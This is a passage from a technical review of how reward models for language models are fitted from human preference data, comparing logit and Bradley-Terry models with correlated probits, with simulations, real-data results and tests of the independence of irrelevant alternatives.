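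### Which guarantees survive

The identification theorem still holds for a low-rank model that includes the noise term, if people can rank any three options together. Without the noise, the rank of $\Sigma$ is too low for the theorem to apply. With a single factor and no noise, at most four of the six rankings of three options can occur, so $\gamma$ is zero.

Embeddings also allow a different argument that needs only rankings within prompts. Writing $W = BB^\top$, the squared distance between two responses is

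$$d_{ij}^2 = (e_i-e_j)^\top W (e_i-e_j) + 2\sigma^2.$$

Each triple gives the ratios of three such distances, and each ratio gives a linear equation in $W$ and $\sigma^2$. With enough varied prompts, these equations determine $W$ and $\sigma^2$ up to a common scale, and $e_i^\top W e_j$ then gives the covariance between responses to different prompts. This is the earlier model of normally distributed tastes over known features, with $W$ restricted to rank $k$. It assumes that a person's taste for bluntness is the same in career advice as in responses about a divorce. Anonymous rankings within prompts cannot test this assumption.

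The upper bound on the number of rankings is of little use here. It doesn't take advantage of low rank, so it still grows like $n^2$, and it requires rankings of options that belong to different prompts. It also doesn't apply to the way people usually fit these models, because it is for an algorithm that estimates each triple separately and then combines the results. In their experiments, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues instead maximise the likelihood by gradient steps, using a linear network that outputs the Cholesky factor of $\Sigma$, in some cases from text embeddings of films. They don't prove that this training finds the best fit, or establish how many rankings it needs.

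The lower bound does not apply here either, because its proof changes one covariance and leaves the others alone, which a model with 9,188 parameters for 50 million covariances generally can't do. Far fewer than 5 billion rankings might therefore be enough. This saving depends on the embeddings capturing what people disagree about. If they leave out sarcasm, for example, more rankings will not correct the covariances between sarcastic responses.

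Observability becomes less plausible as the number of options grows, because among 10,000 responses there will be some triple with a ranking that almost nobody gives. This matters less in the embedding model, where other triples provide evidence about the same $W$. But the argument for identifying $W$ treats the embeddings as known, so a developer who adjusts them during training, as is usual with reward models, also loses the guarantee that $W$ can be identified.

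## Experiments with simulated choosers

The proofs don't show whether ordinary gradient-based fitting finds the right correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose utilities they drew from correlated probits they had specified, so they knew the true correlations. Xu and colleagues instead simulated a population that violates IIA and worked out what a developer gets by training on its choices with methods that assume IIA.

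### Predicting one choice from a ranking of others

In each test, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues gave a model one simulated person's ranking of four options. The model then had to predict which of two other options that person preferred.

Suppose the options all have the same mean utility and fall into two groups, with utilities correlated at 1 within each group and −1 between groups. Someone who ranks two options from the first group above two from the second will also prefer any other option from the first group to any other from the second. A correlated probit with the right covariances predicts this. The logit can't use the ranking, because neither of the options being compared appears in it, so it predicts that everybody will choose the option with the higher score.

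The researchers compared the logit with two correlated probits, one trained on pairwise choices and one on best-of-three choices. All three were trained without records of who made each choice. A fourth method, matrix completion, was trained with these records. It comes from recommender systems and describes each person and each option by a list of 128 numbers, which it uses to predict the person's rating of the option. The table gives each method's median accuracy in percent.

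| Means | Utilities | Logit | Matrix completion | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Independent, equal variances | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal | Independent, random variances | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal | Correlations of 1 and −1 | 50 | 78 | 50 | 79 |
| Equal | Random covariances | 50 | 67 | 51 | 67 |
| Random | Independent, equal variances | 70 | 70 | 66 | 70 |
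| Random | Independent, random variances | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Random | Correlations of 1 and −1 | 79 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Random | Random covariances | 63 | 71 | 68 | 71 |

Much of the top half follows from the formulas. When the means are equal, each option in a pair is equally likely to be chosen, so the logit is right half the time whatever scores it learns. When the utilities are also independent, the ranking of four options carries no information about the other two, so no method can do better than chance.

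The best-of-three probit's 79 percent may be close to the best possible score for its row. If the correlations are exactly 1 and −1 and the means are equal, two options from the same group tie for everyone, and any prediction about them is a guess. With eight options in two equal groups, for example, the two test options come from different groups four times in seven. A perfect predictor would get all of those pairs right and half of the rest, for a score of 79 percent.

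Matrix completion did about as well as the best-of-three probit in every row, but it required records of who made each choice and many observations per person. Anonymous three-way choices can therefore replace such records when people can choose among any three options. The simulated people could do this, but a language model's annotators usually can't.

### Why pairwise data work when the means differ

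The pairwise probit's 95 percent in the seventh row is consistent with the theorem that pairwise data are never enough, because the theorem assumes that $\Sigma$ has rank $n-1$, and correlations of exactly 1 and −1 break this assumption. All the variation then comes from a single number $Z$ for each person, which raises the utilities in one group and lowers those in the other.

Let $A$ and $A'$ belong to the first group and $B$ to the second, with utilities

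$$X_A = 0.5 + Z, \qquad X_{A'} = Z, \qquad X_B = 0.5 - Z,$$

where $Z$ is standard normal. Everybody prefers $A$ to $A'$, because the two differ by 0.5 for every person. $A$ ties with $B$, and $A'$ beats $B$ 40 percent of the time. As with the child's two bicycles and the pony, a probit can fit this only by putting the two similar options close together, here at a distance of zero. Unanimous choices thus show which options belong together, and the remaining pairs give the spacing of the means. If all the means were equal, there would be no unanimous choices and nothing to reveal the groups.

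The logit gets 79 percent in this row because everyone prefers the same option when both come from the same group, and a single score per option can usually capture that. Its errors come mainly from pairs that span the two groups, where the right answer depends on the person's $Z$. The other methods reach 95 percent by using the four ranked options to narrow down $Z$.

The last row is a fairer test of pairwise data, because random covariances do not sort the options into groups. The pairwise probit gets 68 percent there, 5 points more than the logit and 3 fewer than the best-of-three probit. So pairwise choices were enough to achieve more than half of the best-of-three probit's gain over the logit, even though they cannot determine $\Sigma$.

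### Correlations that do not exist

The pairwise probit can also do worse than the logit. With random means and independent utilities of equal variance, the probit scored 66 percent and the logit 70. The probit did worse because it had fitted correlations that the population did not have, as Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' plots of the fitted covariance matrices show. Many covariance matrices fit the pairwise choices equally well, and the likelihood does not favour the one with no correlations. The fitted model then uses a person's ranking of four options to revise its prediction about the other two, although ignoring the ranking would give better predictions.

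False correlations don't lower the score when the means are equal and the utilities are independent, because every prediction is then right half the time. When the true utilities are correlated, the estimated correlations can raise or lower the score. In the third row, the middle half of the pairwise probit's results ranged from 45 to 54 percent, while the logit's were all 50 percent. The plots suggest that the result depended partly on the fit's starting values. A model that starts near the wrong correlations can finish there, and it then predicts worse than chance.

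Lack of data is unlikely to be the cause. Training took 9,000 steps of 1,024 choices each, or about 9 million choices if none repeated, and the theorem implies that more data would not have helped. A developer could add a penalty that pulls the covariances towards zero. This would protect against false correlations in the fifth row, but in the third and fourth rows it would leave a model with no correlations, since all the pairs tie.

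Including unnecessary covariances makes predictions slightly worse, even with three-way data. When utilities were independent with random means and variances, the logit got 72 percent and the best-of-three probit got 70 percent. The logit is the wrong model in this case because it ignores the differences in variance, but it has far fewer parameters to estimate, and the best prediction is almost always the option with the higher mean.

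### A majority that loses in larger choice sets

Xu and colleagues first released their paper in December 2023 and presented it at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They argue that IIA hinders innovation in the format of the queries that annotators answer and in the algorithms that learn from the answers. The argument about query format concerns queries with more than two responses.

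In the simulation, the possible responses to a prompt fall into two categories, $M_1$ and $M_2$. Sixty percent of people prefer any response in $M_1$ to any in $M_2$, and 40 percent prefer the reverse. People are indifferent between responses in the same category. A language model generates the responses that people choose from, and 80 percent of them belong to $M_1$.

Suppose a choice set contains two responses from $M_1$ and one from $M_2$. The 60 percent who prefer $M_1$ split equally between its two responses, as riders do between the red and blue buses, so the three shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit fitted to these shares gives the $M_2$ response the highest score, by $\log(0.4/0.3)$ or 0.29. It then predicts that 57 percent of people would prefer that response to one from $M_1$ in a choice between the two, when in fact 40 percent would. With three responses from $M_1$ and one from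 $M_2$, the shares are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the predicted figure rises to 67 percent.

The opposite error occurs when $M_2$ supplies most of the responses. With one response from $M_1$ and two from $M_2$, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the logit exaggerates the support for $M_1$. The overall result depends on how often each kind of set appears. Let $q$ be the proportion of generated responses in $M_1$, and let each set contain $k$ independently generated responses. If all the scores were equal, the logit would predict that $M_1$ gets a share of choices equal to its share of the responses in the set. Averaged over the sets that contain both categories, this share is

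$$p^* = \frac{q-q^k}{1-q^k-(1-q)^k}.$$

The fit gives $M_1$ the higher score only if the proportion of people who prefer $M_1$ is greater than $p^*$. The table shows the results when $q$ is 80 percent. Its last column shows the fitted model's prediction for a choice between one response from each category. The true figure is 60 percent.

| Responses in each query | Support $M_1$ needs to get the higher score | Predicted preference for $M_1$ over $M_2$ |
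|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 66% | 43% |
| 10 | 78% | 29% |

With 60 percent support, $M_1$ is ahead when people choose between two responses, ties when they choose among three, and falls behind when they choose among four or more. As the sets grow, the support it needs to stay ahead approaches 80 percent, its share of the generated responses. The category that the language model produces most often is at a disadvantage because its responses compete with each other more.

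Training the language model on these scores magnifies the error. In the usual procedure with $\tau = 0.1$ and an initial 80 percent share of $M_1$ responses, rewards learned from pairs raise that share to 99.6 percent, while rewards learned from sets of four reduce it to 17 percent. Most people would therefore be less satisfied with the model after training on sets of four.

The correlated probit can avoid the reversal by assigning correlations close to 1 to responses within the same category. The total for $M_1$ then stays at about 60 percent in any set that contains both categories.

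### Why pairs are safer, and what to do with triples

Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is not pronounced in standard training on pairs, and the first row of the table shows why. When one response comes from each category, 60 percent of people choose the one from $M_1$, and Bradley-Terry can match this exactly with a score difference. How often the language model produces each category affects only the number of informative pairs.

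This reassurance applies only when there are two categories. In the earlier example with good and poor advice in two tones, adding a near-copy of one answer changed the Bradley-Terry ranking of the others, even though people saw only two answers at a time.

This result complicates Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' advice to collect best-of-three data. A probit fitted to those data can capture correlations, but a logit is more likely to give misleading results with them than with pairs. Converting each three-way choice into pairs, with the winner recorded as beating each of the other two, does not solve the problem. In Xu and colleagues' population, Bradley-Terry fitted to such pairs again produces a tie between $M_1$ and $M_2$, because the conversion counts two victories when $M_2$ beats two responses from $M_1$, but only one victory over $M_2$ when one of the $M_1$ responses wins.

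Asking people to rank all three responses and using every pair from the ranking works, because 60% of the pairs with one response from each category then favour $M_1$, as they would if people had seen only those two responses.

### Why a better network would not help

The reversal appears even in the scores that minimise the loss with unlimited data, so it does not come from a shortage of data or a weak reward model. A neural network that fitted the choices more closely would reproduce the reversal more exactly.

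In the population above, a reward model that learned these scores from sets of four would always score a response from $M_2$ above one from $M_1$, so it would correctly predict the choice between them for only 40 percent of people. The same model trained on pairs would be correct for 60 percent.

This calculation covers a single prompt, but a developer's reward model learns from many, and the proportions of similar responses will differ across them. If the preferred kind of response is common for some prompts and rare for others, the errors partly offset each other in a network that learns general preferences, such as a preference for blunt advice.

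### Policies that match choice frequencies

The second argument concerns a different way to train a language model. Maximising a reward tends to concentrate a model's output on whatever the majority prefers. A developer who wants the output to reflect the whole population could instead train the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it produces different responses, to match people's choices. If $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability for response $y$, training adjusts it until

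$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y)+\pi(y')} = P(y \mid \{y,y'\})$$

holds as nearly as possible for every pair. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log \pi(y)$ as the score.

In the same population, 60 percent choose a response from $M_1$ over one from $M_2$, so each $M_1$ response must be 1.5 times as likely as each $M_2$ response. Responses in the same category tie and must be equally likely. If $M_1$ contains ten responses and $|M_2|$ is the number in $M_2$, the policy produces a response from $M_1$ with probability

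$$\frac{10 \times 1.5}{10 \times 1.5 + |M_2|} = \frac{15}{15+|M_2|}.$$

That is 60 percent if $M_2$ also has ten responses. With 100 responses in $M_2$ it is 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is 1.5 percent, although the population's preferences have not changed.

This failure occurs even though the policy is trained on pairs and reproduces every pairwise probability exactly. It arises because a language model draws from all the responses at once, and the policy's formula extends the pairwise odds to the full set by assuming IIA. A correct extension would give each response the share of people who would choose it from the full set, and the shares in $M_1$ would add up to 60 percent however many responses $M_2$ contains.

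The number of responses in a category has little to do with how much people like it. For example, long answers can be worded in many more ways than short ones, so a policy trained like this could favour long answers even if most of the population prefers short ones.

Reward maximisation has the same weakness in a milder form. If the starting model gives every response the same probability and $\tau = 1$, reward maximisation produces the policy above. With $\tau = 0.1$, each $M_1$ response becomes about 58 times as likely as each $M_2$ response. The probability of $M_1$ is then 85 percent when $M_2$ has 100 responses, but 37 percent when it has 1,000. Reducing $\tau$ further would eventually make $M_1$ dominate, but the policy would then underrepresent the minority that matching was supposed to represent.

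### How far the results depend on the chosen population

The reversal in Xu and colleagues' example occurs only if one category is more common than the other among the generated responses. If both are equally common, $p^*$ is 50 percent for sets of any size, and the logit always favours the category that most people prefer. The majority must also be fairly small. When 80 percent of the responses come from $M_1$, no choice set is large enough to reverse a majority of more than 80 percent.

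The result also depends on the assumption that people are indifferent within each category and never choose from the other one. If each person instead follows a logit and gives every response in their preferred category $w$ times the weight of a response in the other, then in the set with two $M_1$ responses and one $M_2$ response, the $M_2$ response is the most common choice only when $w$ is more than 4. At $w = 3$, each $M_1$ response gets 34 percent of the choices and the $M_2$ response gets 33 percent. At $w = 10$, each $M_1$ response gets 32 percent and the $M_2$ response gets 36 percent. The example therefore describes people with strong preferences between kinds of response and weak preferences within them. That seems plausible for a question about a favourite pet, but less so for two explanations of a mathematical proof, where the details of each response matter more.

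Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' simulation favours the probit in a different way. All eight populations have jointly normal utilities, so the probit is the right model for all of them, and the test can't show how well it would perform on populations with separate camps or majority cycles. The largest gains over the logit also come from unusual populations. An advantage of 29 points requires every pair of options to tie and every correlation to be 1 or −1. The advantage is 8 points with random means and covariances, and much smaller in the researchers' own tests on films and sushi.

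Both groups also gave their simulated people definite preferences before asking them anything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* that annotators' responses often do not reflect such preferences. People answer without having an opinion, form a preference on the spot from cues in the context, or interpret the same question differently.

Preferences formed on the spot would reduce the benefit of modelling correlations. If a fifth of people in the third row of the accuracy table chose at random between the last two options but ranked the other four reliably, the best-of-three probit's accuracy would fall from 79 to 73 percent. Random choices among the responses on offer would not remove the reversal that Xu and colleagues describe, however, because they pull the logit's scores towards equality without changing which category scores higher. Cues that influence many people in the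 same way could do more damage. For example, if annotators tended to choose whichever response came first and a developer always put one kind of response first, the effect of the order would appear in either model as a preference for that kind of response.

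## Tests on recorded human choices

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues repeated their prediction test on four datasets of real preferences: rankings of sushi, ratings of jokes, and film ratings from Netflix and from MovieLens, a recommendation site run by researchers. Real tastes may not be jointly normal, so the correlated probit no longer has the advantage of being the true model.

### How people gave their preferences

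Only the sushi dataset, which Toshihiro Kamishima published in 2003, contains rankings. In its first version, sushi A, everyone ranked the same ten kinds of sushi. Sushi B covers 100 kinds, and each person ranked ten of them. The jokes come from Eigentaste, an early recommender system whose users rated jokes on a continuous scale. Netflix and MovieLens users rated films in stars, usually films they had chosen to watch.

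Cherapanamjeri and colleagues turned the ratings into rankings and ordered equally rated options at random, which limits how accurate any method can be on films. For example, if a fifth of the test pairs had equal star ratings, even a perfect predictor would get only half of those pairs right and score 90 percent.

Film ratings pose another problem because people choose what to watch. The theorem about best-of-three data assumes that the same population chooses from every triple, but the people who rated three art-house films are not the same people who rated three action films. Sushi A avoids this problem because every participant ranked every item.

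The researchers trained each model on 90 percent of the people and tested it on the rest, again by predicting one choice using a ranking of four other options. Besides the two probits, the logit and matrix completion, they tried a "direct" method, which estimates the probabilities by counting in the training data, without fitting a model.

### Accuracy on sushi, jokes and films

The table gives median accuracy in percent when each option has its own parameters. The number beside each film dataset is how many ratings a film needed to be included.

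| Dataset | Logit | Matrix completion | Direct | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 61 | 61 | 62 | 59 | 61 |
| MovieLens, 1,000 | 62 | 60 | 58 | 60 | 61 |
| MovieLens, 10,000 | 61 | 60 | 59 | 59 | 61 |
| MovieLens, 50,000 | 59 | 58 | 58 | 55 | 59 |
| Netflix, 10,000 | 61 | 59 | 57 | 59 | 61 |
| Netflix, 100,000 | 62 | 61 | 61 | 59 | 62 |
| Netflix, 150,000 | 61 | 60 | 60 | 56 | 61 |
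| Sushi A | 66 | 67 | 68 | 65 | 68 |
| Sushi B | 67 | 68 | 50 | 66 | 67 |

The best-of-three probit beats the pairwise probit in every row, by 1 to 5 points. It scores 2 points higher than the logit on sushi A, 1 point lower on the first MovieLens row, and the same on the other seven rows.

In the abstract, the researchers claim "improved personalization of human preferences". The logit is the natural baseline for that claim because it predicts the same choice for everyone. Only sushi A shows an improvement over the logit. In the body, the researchers call this gain "modest" and explain that the average differences between options are strong. They use "great improvement" only for the comparison with the pairwise probit, which did worse than the logit on every dataset. A developer who already uses Bradley-Terry scores would have gained almost no accuracy by switching to the correlated probit.

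On the Netflix data, the pairwise probit's accuracy fell from 59 to 56 percent as the minimum number of ratings per film rose from 10,000 to 150,000, while the logit's stayed at 61 or 62 percent. As the impossibility theorem would suggest, more ratings per film did not make up for the information missing from pairwise comparisons.

The researchers also ran tests in which the models worked from descriptions of the options. For films they used embeddings of text from an online film database, and for sushi B they used features supplied with the dataset. The best-of-three probit tied with the logit in all seven tests. On the first MovieLens row both fell to 57 percent, probably because a description gives only a rough idea of how much people like a film.

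Sushi A also gives a rough idea of how much any method could gain. Its 5,000 respondents all ranked the same ten kinds, so for any four kinds, each of the 24 possible rankings has nearly 190 people behind it on average in the training data. The direct method uses those people's preferences and scored 68 percent, the same as the best-of-three probit. The probit therefore seems to have extracted most of what a ranking of four kinds reveals about the other two, and this added only 2 points.

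Counting fails on sushi B, where it scores 50 percent. If each person's ten kinds of sushi were drawn at random from the 100, the chance that any given other person had ranked the same six as the person being tested would be about 1 in 5.7 million. A fitted model can still combine evidence from people whose lists only partly overlap.

Matrix completion beat the best-of-three probit by a point on sushi B and lost to it by a point on sushi A, but it depends heavily on having many observations per person. When the researchers left only three observations per person in the training data, its accuracy on sushi A fell from 67 to 53 percent, and the best-of-three probit's fell from 67 to 62. The logit, at 64 percent, was more accurate than both. Across the ten datasets in this second experiment, the logit was always at least as accurate as the best-of-three probit, and it led by about 2 points on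 each sushi dataset. The probit can therefore learn from anonymous data, but it needs more data than the logit before its extra parameters improve its predictions.

### Why correlations add so little accuracy

When a strong majority prefers one option, personalising predictions can improve their accuracy only a little. Suppose that the difference in utility between two options is normally distributed across people, and that a model uses a person's ranking of four other options to estimate how far that person's difference departs from the average. Let $R$ be the correlation between the estimated and true departures. The percentage of correct predictions then depends on $R$ and on the share of people who prefer each option.

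| $R$ | Population splits evenly | 66 percent prefer one option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 81% |

An estimate that correlates 0.3 with people's preferences raises prediction accuracy by 10 percentage points when people split evenly between two options, but by only 1 point when two thirds choose the same option. With a two-thirds majority, the estimate changes the prediction for the 8 percent of people who seem least like the majority, and those changed predictions are right 56 percent of the time. The probit's 29-point gain in the simulations came from a population that split evenly on every pair of options.

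Accuracy also does not measure everything the probit learns. With $R = 0.3$ and a 66 percent majority, someone whose estimate is one standard deviation above the average has a 77 percent chance of preferring the majority's option, and someone one standard deviation below has a 55 percent chance. The best guess is the same for both people, so a count of correct guesses does not reflect the model's ability to tell them apart. A score based on the predicted probabilities, like the training loss, would reflect it. The test also has little data on each person. Someone who had already made fifty choices would be easier to predict than someone who had ranked four options.

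### What the films have in common

Most of the correlations fitted to the Netflix data seem to reflect recognisable tastes. Besides the two volumes of *Kill Bill*, positively correlated pairs include *Spider-Man* and its sequel (0.56) and the first two *Lord of the Rings* films (0.66). *American Beauty* and *Being John Malkovich*, which probably share an audience although they are not a series, also had a correlation of 0.66. Negatively correlated pairs include *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation* (−0.45) and *Maid in Manhattan* and *The Royal Tenenbaums* (−0.42).

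Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe the negatively correlated pairs as combining critically acclaimed films with Hollywood comedies and blockbusters. These correlations are relative to each person's own average, so people who liked *Lost in Translation* may still have enjoyed *Independence Day*.

The MovieLens results are harder to believe. The strongest positive correlations include *Father of the Bride Part II* with the James Bond film *GoldenEye*, at 0.61, and *Braveheart* with *Little Women*, at 0.53. The most negative, −0.46, is between two romantic comedies, *Much Ado About Nothing* and *The Truth About Cats & Dogs*. Some of these pairs may reflect a real pattern in who rated what. But a large covariance matrix has thousands of entries, and picking the most extreme favours those with the largest errors. The longer MovieLens list in the paper's appendix can't be used to check this,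 because it repeats the Netflix pairs.

Everyone ranked every kind of sushi, and the correlations are easier to check by common sense. For example, people who liked cucumber rolls tended not to like toro (fatty tuna).

### Choosing a menu

Even when correlations hardly help to predict a single choice, they can matter a good deal to someone choosing a set of options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues asked each fitted model for the best sushi menu of a given size, on the assumption that every customer picks their favourite item from it. The best menu is the one with the highest average value of the largest utility,

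$$\max_{R:\,|R|=N}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\in R} X_i\Big].$$

For the logit, this average equals $\log\sum_{i\in R} e^{s_i}$ plus a constant. The sum is largest when the menu contains the $N$ highest-scoring items, so the best menu under the logit always consists of those items, however similar they are.

For two items in a correlated probit, the average is

$$\mu_i\,\Phi(a) + \mu_j\,\Phi(-a) + d_{ij}\,\varphi(a), \qquad a = \frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{d_{ij}},$$

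where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal. If the two means are equal, the second item adds $0.4\,d_{ij}$ to the value of the menu. A near-copy adds almost nothing, and an item that appeals to different people adds a lot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fatty tuna has a mean utility of 1, ordinary tuna 0.8 and sea urchin 0.4. Let the two kinds of tuna be 0.5 apart and the sea urchin 2 from each of them. Most people prefer either kind of tuna to sea urchin. But adding sea urchin to a menu of fatty tuna raises the menu's value from 1 to 1.53, while adding ordinary tuna raises it to only 1.12. The people who gain most from the sea urchin are those who dislike tuna and had nothing they wanted to order.

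The real menus followed this pattern. Every model's one-item menu was toro. For two items, the logit gave toro and maguro (ordinary tuna), the pairwise probit gave toro and eel, and the best-of-three probit gave sea urchin and a tuna. It is unclear which tuna, because the paper calls it "maguro (fatty tuna)" but everywhere else translates maguro as tuna and uses toro for fatty tuna. The reasoning would be the same for either fish, because the fitted model gives sea urchin a high variance and a negative correlation with both.

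The researchers checked the menus against the rankings of people outside the training data. For menus of two and three items, the best-of-three probit's menus included the favourite sushi of more people than the other models' menus did. This is the clearest practical benefit in the paper's tests on real data, and the same fit improved pairwise accuracy by 2 points.

A restaurant may not need a correlated probit to find the menu that includes the most people's favourites. The share of people whose favourite is on a menu is the sum of its items' shares of first choices, so anyone with full rankings could find the best menu by counting first places. The logit did badly because its scores came from pairs, and IIA predicts poorly which item people would choose from all ten. Correlations become necessary when customers whose favourite is missing still care about getting their second or third choice,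 or when nobody has ranked the whole list.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues acknowledge that having a favourite on the menu is not the same as welfare, since someone who likes their second choice nearly as much might hardly miss the first. The model's own measure accounts for strength of preference. It also gives more weight to a divisive item, because the normal distribution that fits the choices implies that some people love it, though the choices alone cannot confirm this.

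### Testing independence directly

These accuracy scores don't show whether IIA holds for real choices, because a model that contradicts the facts can still predict well, as the logit did on films. Statisticians have therefore tested IIA directly. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, explain that these tests check whether certain quantities have the same distribution whatever else is on offer, as they should if IIA holds. Similarly, older tests from economics compare the estimates from a logit fitted to all the choices with those from a logit fitted with some options left out.

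Benson and colleagues applied their tests to several kinds of behaviour. Tomkins describes two of the datasets in the slides *When Big Data Meets Discrete Choice*. In one, people searched for Japanese food and clicked on one of the types of restaurant that appeared. In the other, a choice set was the last three genres of music someone had played on last.fm, and the choice was the genre they played next.

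Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite the 2016 paper as evidence that many datasets violate IIA. Tomkins's own summary of recent results on whether IIA holds is "Sometimes yes, sometimes no". These statements are compatible, so a developer needs to check each kind of choice separately. Where IIA fails, a nested logit is an alternative to a full covariance matrix. Benson and colleagues learned one from the data in such cases, using a new algorithm to find the nests, and it predicted choices better than the ordinary logit.

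Checking a single suspected violation takes a fairly small sample. If the car and the two buses have equal average appeal, and the buses have a correlation of 0.8, adding the blue bus raises the odds of choosing the car over the red bus from 1 to 1.5. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this change at the usual 5 percent level, a researcher would need to offer the car and the red bus to about 470 people and all three options to another 470. With a correlation of 0.5, each group would need about 1,500 people.

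A test for every possible violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives must cover every choice set, because a violation could be confined to a few of them. Ten options form 1,013 choice sets of two or more, and twenty options form over a million. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) proves that the number of recorded choices such a test needs grows exponentially with the number of options. For a test that covers only pairs, the paper's lower bound grows in proportion to the number of options. But a test on pairs checks only whether Bradley-Terry can reproduce the pairwise probabilities, so it would miss the violation in the bus example, where every pair of options ties.

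### Two surveys about food

Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, tested IIA on similarity judgements. Participants saw a picture of a target food and chose which of three or four others was most like it. Although this task differs from choosing a preferred food, a logit for it has the same form, with a separate set of scores for each target.

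For the first survey, the researchers wrote pairs of questions designed to break IIA, and 207 people answered one version of each. The most striking pair offered kiwi, raspberry and a third fruit. When the third fruit was a strawberry, more people chose the kiwi, and when it was a pear, more people chose the raspberry. For the second survey, the researchers drew 100 sets of four foods at random and asked about each full set and the four sets of three left by removing one food. About 30 people answered each question.

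IIA failed in both surveys. If IIA had held, a misfit as large as the one observed would have had probability 0.000015 in the first survey and 0.00002 in the second. A more cautious Bayesian check gave 0.041 and 0.0056. Corrêa and colleagues also estimated the size of the violations by letting each score shift at random between choice sets. In the randomly drawn questions, the typical shift was 0.21, enough to turn a 50–50 split between two foods into 57–43. In the questions written to break IIA, the shift was 0.29 and the corresponding split 60–40. For data simulated to obey IIA, the estimated shift averaged 0.05.

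The random survey is more informative for anyone collecting preference data, because it suggests that violations also occur outside examples designed to produce them. The violations are moderate, though, and a logit that is off by 7 points on an even split would still usually predict the more popular option when there is a clear favourite.

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the violations to context effects, meaning that the foods on offer change how people judge similarity. They rule out a mixture of different kinds of people by testing whether anyone's answers were unusually improbable given everyone else's. One person's answers were, and with that person excluded, the test showed no sign of a mixed population. But the test would not detect some mixtures. If two equally large groups gave opposite answers to every question, each answer would have an estimated probability of one half, and nobody's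 answers would look unusual.

A correlated probit with stable utilities could also explain the kiwi and raspberry results without context effects. A strawberry resembles a raspberry, so it takes choices mainly from the raspberry, as the blue bus takes riders from the red one. A pear takes choices mainly from the kiwi. The model could not explain a fruit being chosen more often when another is added. The handmade questions can't test for this, because each replaces the third fruit with a different one instead of adding a fruit to a pair.

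Separating these explanations requires comparing the logit with specific alternative models. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) do this for preferences, using a likelihood-ratio test of whether a richer model fits better than the logit by more than chance would explain. Corrêa and colleagues could not use such a test because no model of context effects in similarity judgements was available yet.

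The correlated probit does not always explain choices best in these comparisons. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) cite a 2014 study by Webb, Glimcher and Louie in which a normalization model explained people's choices better than a multinomial probit. In a normalization model, which comes from research on neurons, the brain scales the value of each option by the values of the others on offer. Adding a valuable third option then makes people worse at distinguishing the first two. The normalization model describes noise in one person's judgement, whereas the probit's covariances usually describe differences between people. Both could affect the same data.

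### When an option drops out

Economists and political scientists usually compare the logit and the probit by asking what would happen if the choice set changed. *Survey Statistics* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, uses the example of a two-round election. Suppose 40 percent of voters choose Left in the first round, 30 percent choose Right and 30 percent choose Other, and Other then drops out. Under IIA, Left would win the runoff with 57 percent, but Left could actually get anything from 40 to 70 percent, depending on how Other's voters choose.

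In a correlated probit, this depends on the correlation between voters' utilities for Right and Other. The table assumes that all variances are 1 and that Left is uncorrelated with both. Each row uses means that reproduce the first-round result exactly.

| Correlation between Right and Other | Left's share of the runoff |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | 62% |
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 47% |

In 1998 the political scientists R. Michael Alvarez and Jonathan Nagler compared several such models on simulated data and on surveys from multiparty elections. They found a multinomial probit was better than a conditional logit at estimating the effects of adding or removing a party. In 1978 Hausman and Wise found a similar gap between the two models' predictions for commuters.

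All three rows of the table fit the first-round result equally well, so the correlation has to be estimated from other information, usually how votes vary with voters' characteristics. Suppose a survey also records whether each voter owns a home. This gives two sets of vote shares instead of one, which adds two numbers to fit, but the model also gains two coefficients, for the effect of owning a home on support for Right and for Other relative to Left. It can therefore still match the data perfectly at any correlation. With a finer characteristic such as income, the correlation does affect the fit, but only through the exact shape of the curves that relate income to votes.

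The economist Michael Keane showed in 1992 that this makes probit estimates fragile. Even when the parameters are identifiable in principle, changing the covariances and coefficients together can leave the likelihood almost the same, so very different correlations are hard to tell apart in an ordinary sample. The estimated correlation might be 0.8 for one sample of voters and 0 for the next, reversing the predicted winner of the runoff.

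Keane's remedy was to use variables that affect the utility of some options but not others. For example, if the fare on the red bus goes up and its riders switch to the blue bus instead of driving, the two buses must be close substitutes. Travel data often contain fares and journey times that differ between options, while a voter's age or income can affect support for every candidate. Best-of-three data provide this evidence more directly, because a researcher can remove an option and see what people choose instead.

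## The preference data collected for language models

The correlated probit requires either choices among three or more options or several choices by the same person. Most preference data for language models provide neither. According to Liu and colleagues, a typical record has a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Developers often collect more than this but discard the rest before training.

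### Rankings cut into pairs

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs (6 for four responses, 36 for nine) and trained the reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. Their 33,000 training prompts would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

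Labelers for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) were already choosing among four options, where guessing would produce 25 percent agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, but with the hired labelers only 38 percent on one task and 46 percent on another.

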